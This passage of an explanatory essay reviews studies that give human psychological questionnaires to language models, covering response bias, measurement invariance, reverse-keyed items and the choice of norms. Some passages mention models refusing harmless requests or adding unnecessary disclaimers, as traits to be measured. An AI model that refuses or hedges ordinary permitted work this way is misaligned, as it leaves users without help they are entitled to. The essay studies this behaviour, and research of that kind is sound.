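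A July 2026 revision added controlled experiments. In one, the interviewer was warm, was neutral, used cognitive therapy techniques or kept an emotional distance, and then gave the GAD-7 one item at a time in the same conversation. The average scores were 13.1 after warm interviews and 14.0 after cognitive therapy, but almost 0 after the other two. The models could name the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, so recognising a health questionnaire doesn't always lead to healthy answers, and the role set up by the conversation seems to matter more.

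*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* tested 22 models on eleven inventories in Russian, using a prompt that began by telling the model it was human. Most of its results didn't use norms or cut-offs. It rescaled every score to a range of 0 to 100 and described some results as "elevated".

Without a norm, it is hard to tell what counts as elevated. The general population averages about 3 on the GAD-7, which rescales to 14, while the American average for agreeableness mentioned earlier (3.78 out of 5) rescales to 70. A rescaled score of 50 would be above the cut-off for anxiety but well below average for agreeableness. The study ranks a model's most pronounced traits by rescaled scores, so its ranking partly reflects differences between the questionnaires.

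The study also compared 15 people with the chatbots they regularly use and found correlations of 0.44 to 0.88 across 40 scales, which it interprets as partial alignment with users. But most people score low on symptoms and higher on traits like openness, so two strangers' profiles would probably correlate too. Pairing each person with someone else's chatbot would test whether the alignment is specific to the user. Subtracting the human average from each scale before computing the correlations would also help, and requires no assumption about whether chatbots can be depressed.

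### Three ways to understand the comparison

One defence of human norms is that they indicate how a model's output would strike a user. People are used to hearing descriptions of worry and shame from other people, so a chatbot may come across as severely anxious if it describes itself the way a severely anxious person would. Khadangi and colleagues warn that users might see such a chatbot as a fellow sufferer, or that it might echo their own negative beliefs.

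Their interviews give this view some support. Warm interviews produced high GAD-7 scores and about two human-like self-descriptions per answer, while distant ones produced scores of 0 and almost no such language. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* similarly found that GPT-4 sent people far more negative messages when told to act anxious. But neither result shows that a model's questionnaire score predicts how anxious it seems to users. Khadangi and colleagues had no human participants, and no user would see O'Malley's naive totals, which add up answers from separate calls. Researchers could test the idea by having people rate how anxious models with different scores seem in ordinary conversations.

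A more modest view uses the norm only as a scale for measuring change, without making any claim about a population. This works well for the shifts reported by O'Malley and by Salecha and colleagues, where the question is how much a change in presentation matters. It would also work for the 37-point rise in GPT-4's anxiety score, but it can't justify calling the resulting score "high anxiety", because a band refers both to a position on the scale and to what that position means for people. It also can't explain a shift, because it measures only the size of the change, which could result from social desirability, a new role or the loss of a habit of picking middle options.

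The strongest objection to comparing models' answers with human norms is that the norms are meaningless when the items have no life to refer to. This applies clearly to the sleep question, and even more clearly to the AUDIT's questions about drinking. Some models' outputs express the same objection. Claude declined to act as a therapy client or to treat the questionnaires as descriptions of its own inner life. In the Russian-language study, o4-mini's explanation for one set of answers was that it had no real self on which to base preferences and was not allowed to lie, so it had answered "1" throughout. Such explanations may not reflect how a model produced its answers, but identical answers given for that reason should not be averaged.

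The objection is much weaker when a model is supposed to imitate people. The items then refer to the lives of the people it imitates, and the human norm is what it should match. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, argue that simulated respondents must reproduce the variability of human answers and the relationships between traits, not just produce plausible scores. By that standard, O'Malley's models did badly on the PHQ-9, whether or not a model can be depressed.

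It is also weaker for items about behaviour. Researchers can check a statement about being polite or careful against what a model does in conversations and tasks, even if questions about sleep don't apply to it. They would still need evidence of measurement invariance before comparing the model's average score with a human average.

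## Fifty-six models on a personality inventory built for people

Peereboom and colleagues looked for measurement invariance by treating repeated runs of one model as different people, but such runs may differ only by noise. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) instead counted each of 56 models as one respondent. They found that the models' answers differed mainly because some models favoured the high end of the answer scale and others the low end, regardless of the statement's content.

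The researchers tested 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including three GPT-5.4 and three Claude models, which they queried in April and May 2026. Every model took the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five questionnaire with 60 statements per trait. An archive holds 20,993 people's answers to this questionnaire. The models also completed 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking, such as choosing between gambles labelled A and B. For comparison, 1,507 people had completed the whole set in a laboratory. The researchers gave the models each item in a fresh chat at temperature 0.

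### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer with one equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5) and θ is the respondent's trait level. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias, b, is positive if the respondent tends to agree and negative if they tend to disagree, and ε is noise.

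A high level of neuroticism raises answers to "I worry about things" and lowers answers to "I keep my cool". Bias moves both answers in the same direction. Over many items the noise roughly cancels out, which leaves two averages:

- forward-keyed items: F = θ + b
- reverse-keyed items, before flipping: R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

- trait estimate = m + (F − R)/2
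- bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that answers 4 to everything has F = 4 and R = 4, so its trait estimate is 3 and its bias estimate is 1. The table compares it with two other invented respondents. (The table and the recalculations below are not in the papers and use rounded figures.)

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias | Score if all items are forward-keyed | Score with 33 forward and 27 reverse items |
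| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Leans towards agreeing | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.55 |
| Has no bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last column uses the mix of items on the IPIP-NEO's neuroticism scale. For the model that always answers 4, the forward-keyed items count as 4 and the flipped reverse-keyed items as 2, so the score is (33 × 4 + 27 × 2)/60 = 3.1. On the all-forward scale, all three respondents score 4, and no statistical analysis of that scale could tell them apart. If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the general formula is

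score = trait + bias × (1 − 2p)

As on the Short Dark Triad, a trait estimate of 3 may just mean that the model ignored the statements.

### What the models differed in

If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with a high F tend to have a low R, and the correlation between F and R is negative. If they differ mostly in bias, those with a high F also tend to have a high R, and the correlation is positive. These are the correlations across respondents:

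| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

When noise is negligible, a correlation of r means that bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance between respondents. For neuroticism, that share is 84% among models and 9% among people. Across the five traits, it is 81–90% among models and 9–16% among people.

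Five models each gave the same number for all 300 statements. Without them, the correlations are still between +0.55 and +0.74, which puts the bias share at 78–87%.

These shares describe variation in the models' raw answers, not in their final scores. On the neuroticism scale, the 27 reverse-keyed items cancel 90% of the bias. By the formula for scores, bias would then account for only about 5% of the variance in the models' neuroticism scores, compared with 84% if every item were forward-keyed. The IPIP-NEO's balance of forward- and reverse-keyed items therefore keeps most of the bias out of its totals. The Short Dark Triad's Machiavellianism scale is entirely forward-keyed, so none of the bias cancels.

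The bias share could also be high because models have similar trait levels. If training had made them all equally agreeable, for example, there would be little trait variance. The trait estimates don't fit this explanation well, since they clustered near the midpoint on every trait. But the models were given one statement at a time, and a longer prompt might have produced clearer profiles, as it did for GPT-4 in Salecha and colleagues' study.

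### High consistency on one-sided scales

Response bias can produce high internal consistency, which psychologists often treat as a sign that the items of a scale measure the same thing. Suppose bias alone makes every pair of items on a ten-item, all-forward scale correlate at 0.6. Cronbach's alpha is then 0.94, which looks excellent. If five of the ten items are instead reverse-keyed, flipping their scores leaves the 20 pairs with the same keying correlated at 0.6 but makes the 25 pairs with opposite keying correlate at −0.6, so the average correlation falls to −0.07.

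The models' results followed this pattern closely. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues compared the proportion of reverse-keyed items with the average correlation between items. The two correlated at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, their consistency was close to zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52.

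The pattern held for the open-weight models under ten set-ups, including some that showed earlier items in the same prompt or reversed the order of the options. Reverse-keyed statements often contain a negation, which models may misread, but leaving out the negated statements barely changed the IPIP-NEO results.

The −0.95 is less precise than its published confidence interval of −0.98 to −0.90 suggests, because the 29 measures come from only 13 questionnaires and tasks. In one of the gambling tasks, keying also coincides with whether the gambles involve gains or losses. A model that consistently took risks only to avoid losses would therefore seem to have a response bias.

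Even so, the choice of items can change a model's apparent personality. A model that always answers 4 scores 4 for neuroticism if only the forward-keyed items are used and 2 if only the reverse-keyed items are used, so a researcher could make it look anxious or calm without changing the model or the prompt.

### Larger models, proprietary models and other limits

Among the open-weight models, larger ones had only slightly less bias. The correlation between bias and the logarithm of model size was between −0.14 and −0.25 across the five traits, and none was significant. The proprietary models had less bias than the open-weight ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism.

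Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range, but that conclusion depends on which human figure the models are compared with. The proprietary models had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. They look more biased when compared with the average human profile, but so would most individual people, because averaging cancels one person's tendency to agree against another's tendency to disagree.

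The researchers also acknowledge that ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions, and these models took the test only with one item per chat. Using temperature 0 could exaggerate a slight bias, although the researchers doubt that random sampling would change much, given the size of the effects. They also count Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B as separate respondents, but models from one family share much of their training, so the 56 models amount to fewer than 56 independent observations.

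The cause of the bias is unknown. A general habit of agreeing with users doesn't explain it, because some models leaned toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing. Separating out the bias also doesn't remove the effect of social desirability. A model trained to sound kind would agree with kind statements and reject unkind ones, and the equation would count that pattern as a trait.

### Why comparing averages requires scalar invariance

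Response bias is one way in which a test can work differently in two groups. To check for such differences, psychologists describe the answer to each item as

x = α + λ × trait + noise

The loading, λ, is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept, α, is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, which researchers often set as the average of a reference group. As *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains, measurement invariance has three levels, each stricter than the last:

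- Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the same traits in both groups.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit rise in the trait means the same thing in both groups.
- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts.

To see why comparing averages requires equal intercepts, suppose trait level 0 is the human average and one unit is one human SD. An item has a loading of 0.6 for both people and models, but its intercept is 3.5 for people and 3.9 for models, because models lean towards agreeing. A model with an average human trait level will then answer 3.9 on average. Anyone using the human formula would infer a trait level of (3.9 − 3.5)/0.6 = 0.67, which is about the 75th percentile.

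The example has metric invariance, so a researcher could still compare two models. But every comparison between a model and people would be off by two-thirds of an SD, and more runs would not reduce the error. *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning* describes the same problem between groups of people, when one group's habit of giving higher ratings produces a difference in averages.

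Balanced keying corrects part of this. If models have an average bias of +0.4, their intercepts are 0.4 higher on forward-keyed items and 0.4 lower on reverse-keyed items after flipping, so the shifts cancel in the total. Balancing can't correct for unequal loadings or for items that don't measure the same trait in models.

### Two Big Five tests that models failed

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) tested the now outdated GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 for response bias and configural invariance.

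To measure bias, each model was given a 50-item IPIP questionnaire, and its results were compared with answers from about a million people. "Agree bias" is the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed items after flipping their scores, which is exactly twice the bias estimate that Meyer and colleagues later used. Agree bias was 1.5 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, 0.6 for GPT-4 and close to 0 for the average person. GPT-4's was higher than 89% of people's.

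Testing configural invariance requires answers that vary, and the models' answers hardly varied even at higher temperatures. Sühr and colleagues therefore had each model answer the 60-item BFI-2, a newer version of the Big Five Inventory, as 100 fictional people, such as someone who loves to hike. In human data, the items form five groups that match the five traits, but they did not form these groups in any model's answers.

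The researchers also used a fit index with a maximum of 1, where 0.95 or more counts as acceptable. In the simplest analysis, GPT-4's answers fitted about as well as people's (0.78 against 0.79). When the researchers divided each trait into three parts, the index rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. GPT-4's alpha was still higher than people's (0.92 against 0.87), so high consistency was again misleading. Because the answers failed at the configural level, the researchers couldn't go on to test metric or scalar invariance.

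*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026, first posted in July 2025) goes further, arguing that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop AI-specific ones. It compares using human tests on AI to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot was dead.

Their numerical example is an item about being inventive. In people, the item has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, meaning that the trait explains about 36% of the variance in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%. This example has the same weakness as Peereboom and colleagues' analysis of repeated runs. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

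A more convincing argument in the paper is that comparing averages can't refute the assumption that a model has a personality. A researcher can call the model humanlike if its scores are close to the human average, or say it has a different personality if they aren't. Checking whether the answers have the expected structure is a stronger test of the assumption, because a model can fail it.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that invariance is too strict a standard for models that imitate people, since it often fails between human cultures too. That is a fair objection to using invariance to score how realistic a simulation is, but it doesn't make comparing averages any safer, because researchers also can't simply compare two countries' averages when scalar invariance fails between them.

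### Evidence that some scores are valid

The most detailed evidence in favour of personality tests for models comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO-300, the older Big Five Inventory and eleven related tests. Each model answered as 1,250 simulated respondents, one for each combination of 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes"), five wordings of the instructions and five answer formats.

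Several models trained to follow instructions did well. GPT-4o's scores for the same trait on the two personality tests had an average correlation of 0.90, which was 0.48 higher than the typical correlation between different traits. For base models, the same-trait correlation was close to zero. In the larger models, simulated respondents who scored high on agreeableness also scored low on aggression, as people do. The researchers could also raise or lower a trait by adding adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent" to the prompt, and this changed the social media posts the models wrote.

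Serapio-García and colleagues varied the character a model was playing, while Meyer and colleagues used the same IPIP-NEO but varied the model and assigned no character. Their results need not conflict, because a model could play many characters consistently even if its own default answers mostly reflected response bias. The 1,250 respondents share 50 self-descriptions, so they are not independent.

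A model's ability to play a character well doesn't justify comparing its default score with a human norm. The main evidence is correlations, which don't change if every score is too high by the same amount. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high correlates perfectly with an accurate one, but comparing its readings with population norms would make people look heavier than they are.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, from September 2026, instead tests whether default profiles are stable enough to recognise. It gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and English. A classifier trained on four of the runs identified which model produced the fifth with about 84% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained on answers in one language and tested on the other, it was 73% to 78% accurate.

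The items a model left unanswered were also distinctive enough to identify it in 67% to 78% of cases. After up to five attempts per item, DeepSeek-V3.2 had given no valid answer to 38% of the items, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

This is good evidence that the models' answers differ in reproducible ways, but it doesn't answer the invariance objection. A model that always answers 4 is stable, and a classifier could tell it apart from one that always answers 2. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias is stable within a model, especially across similar questionnaires. The September study used a second prompt wording, but only to measure how much the answers changed, so its accuracy figures don't show whether a model would remain recognisable after rewording.

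*Measuring Behavioural Signatures* uses people's scores as a benchmark for distributions and says they don't establish psychological equivalence. Its nine models generally scored above people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, whereas the 56 models clustered near the midpoint. Its prompt explained how to apply the statements to an AI, and its panel contained only recent systems from large providers rather than dozens of smaller open-weight ones. The prompt and the choice of models probably both affect how much of the variation comes from bias.

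### Questionnaires written for models

Developers may care more about whether a score predicts a model's behaviour than whether it means the same thing as it does for people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and moral values with their behaviour in tasks such as writing reference letters and recommending neighbourhoods. The scores correlated with each other roughly as they do in people, but their correlations with behaviour were weak or negative. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women that emphasised warmth and generosity.

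One explanation is that human questionnaires cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about behaviours typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

The answers formed five groups that Contreras calls responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. All five had an alpha of at least 0.93 and reappeared in a second set of runs. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the models. Three language models rated all of these responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

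The average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the human ratings was only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.18. People and the judging models agreed reasonably well on the models' behaviour (0.51), so the behaviour ratings weren't just noise. People saw clear differences in how guarded the models were, but the guardedness score had a correlation of −0.14 with their ratings. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but the verbosity score barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

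With 25 models, the correlations for individual traits are very uncertain, and the 20 prompts used to get the ordinary responses cover only a small part of what models do. But the result counts against the idea that new questions are enough. A questionnaire can ask about the right behaviours and still fail to predict them, because answering questions about refusals is a different task from refusing. Two of the five scales also kept few reverse-keyed items, so response bias may have contributed to their high consistency.

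Contreras also found that the responsiveness score correlated at 0.53 with the judging models' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's. Researchers who checked a questionnaire only against ratings by other language models could therefore conclude that it works even if its scores barely match people's ratings.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) calculates how likely a model is to produce each of several possible replies to realistic user messages, instead of asking the model to describe itself. Each reply is labelled with the value or trait it expresses. This is closer to what users see, although the resulting profile depends on who wrote and labelled the replies. The method also requires access to a model's probabilities, which were available for only 7 of Contreras's 25 models.

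An easier fix would be to keep the existing statements and reverse the answer scale for half of them. Meyer and colleagues suggest that this might separate bias from trait, but they haven't tested it. Reversing the scale for all the statements did not solve the problem.

### Which models would supply the norm?

Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour well would need something to compare its scores with. *MindShift*, whose norm consists of language models, rescaled its scores so that 50 is the average model and each 10 points is one standard deviation between models:

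rescaled score = 50 + 10 × (score − model average)/SD between models

A model's rescaled score depends on which other models are in the group. Suppose a norm includes ten models. Five are versions of one company's system and all score 4.4, while five from other companies score 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0. The average is 4.0, so a new model that scores 4.0 gets a rescaled score of 50. If each company counts only once, the average falls to 3.73, and the same model gets 56, which is at about the 73rd percentile.

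Many language models are modified versions of the same base model, and models from different companies may learn from much of the same text. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on a small number of originals. A norm based on all 4,500 would mostly describe the originals that people had modified most often. People are related too, but a national sample is meant to represent a population counted in a census, and one person's answers are not usually a slightly modified copy of another's.

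The effect can be large even in a carefully chosen panel. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the groups of items usually stayed much the same. But without OpenAI's four models, a sixth of the panel, the similarity between the old and new verbosity groups fell to 0.61 (0.95 or more counts as equivalent).

The population could also be all publicly available models, weighted equally or by how many people use them, or one model from each developer. A norm weighted by use would show how a new model compares with the models people typically encounter, while a norm based on one model per developer would show how it compares with the range of companies' approaches. Any of these norms would go out of date quickly, because developers release new models every few months.

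A norm based on models doesn't guarantee invariance either, since an item can work differently in two models, just as it can in models and people. If the scale has no reverse-keyed items, the norm may mainly rank models by how readily they agree with statements. In Meyer and colleagues' panel, for example, a model's rank on a neuroticism scale with only forward-keyed items would mostly reflect its response bias.

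For now, the easiest model-based norm to defend is a comparison with a named list of models, such as "higher than 18 of these 25 models, tested in early 2026". Some questions don't need a norm. A developer who wants to know whether a model refuses too many harmless requests can send it a clearly described set of such requests and report the percentage it refuses.
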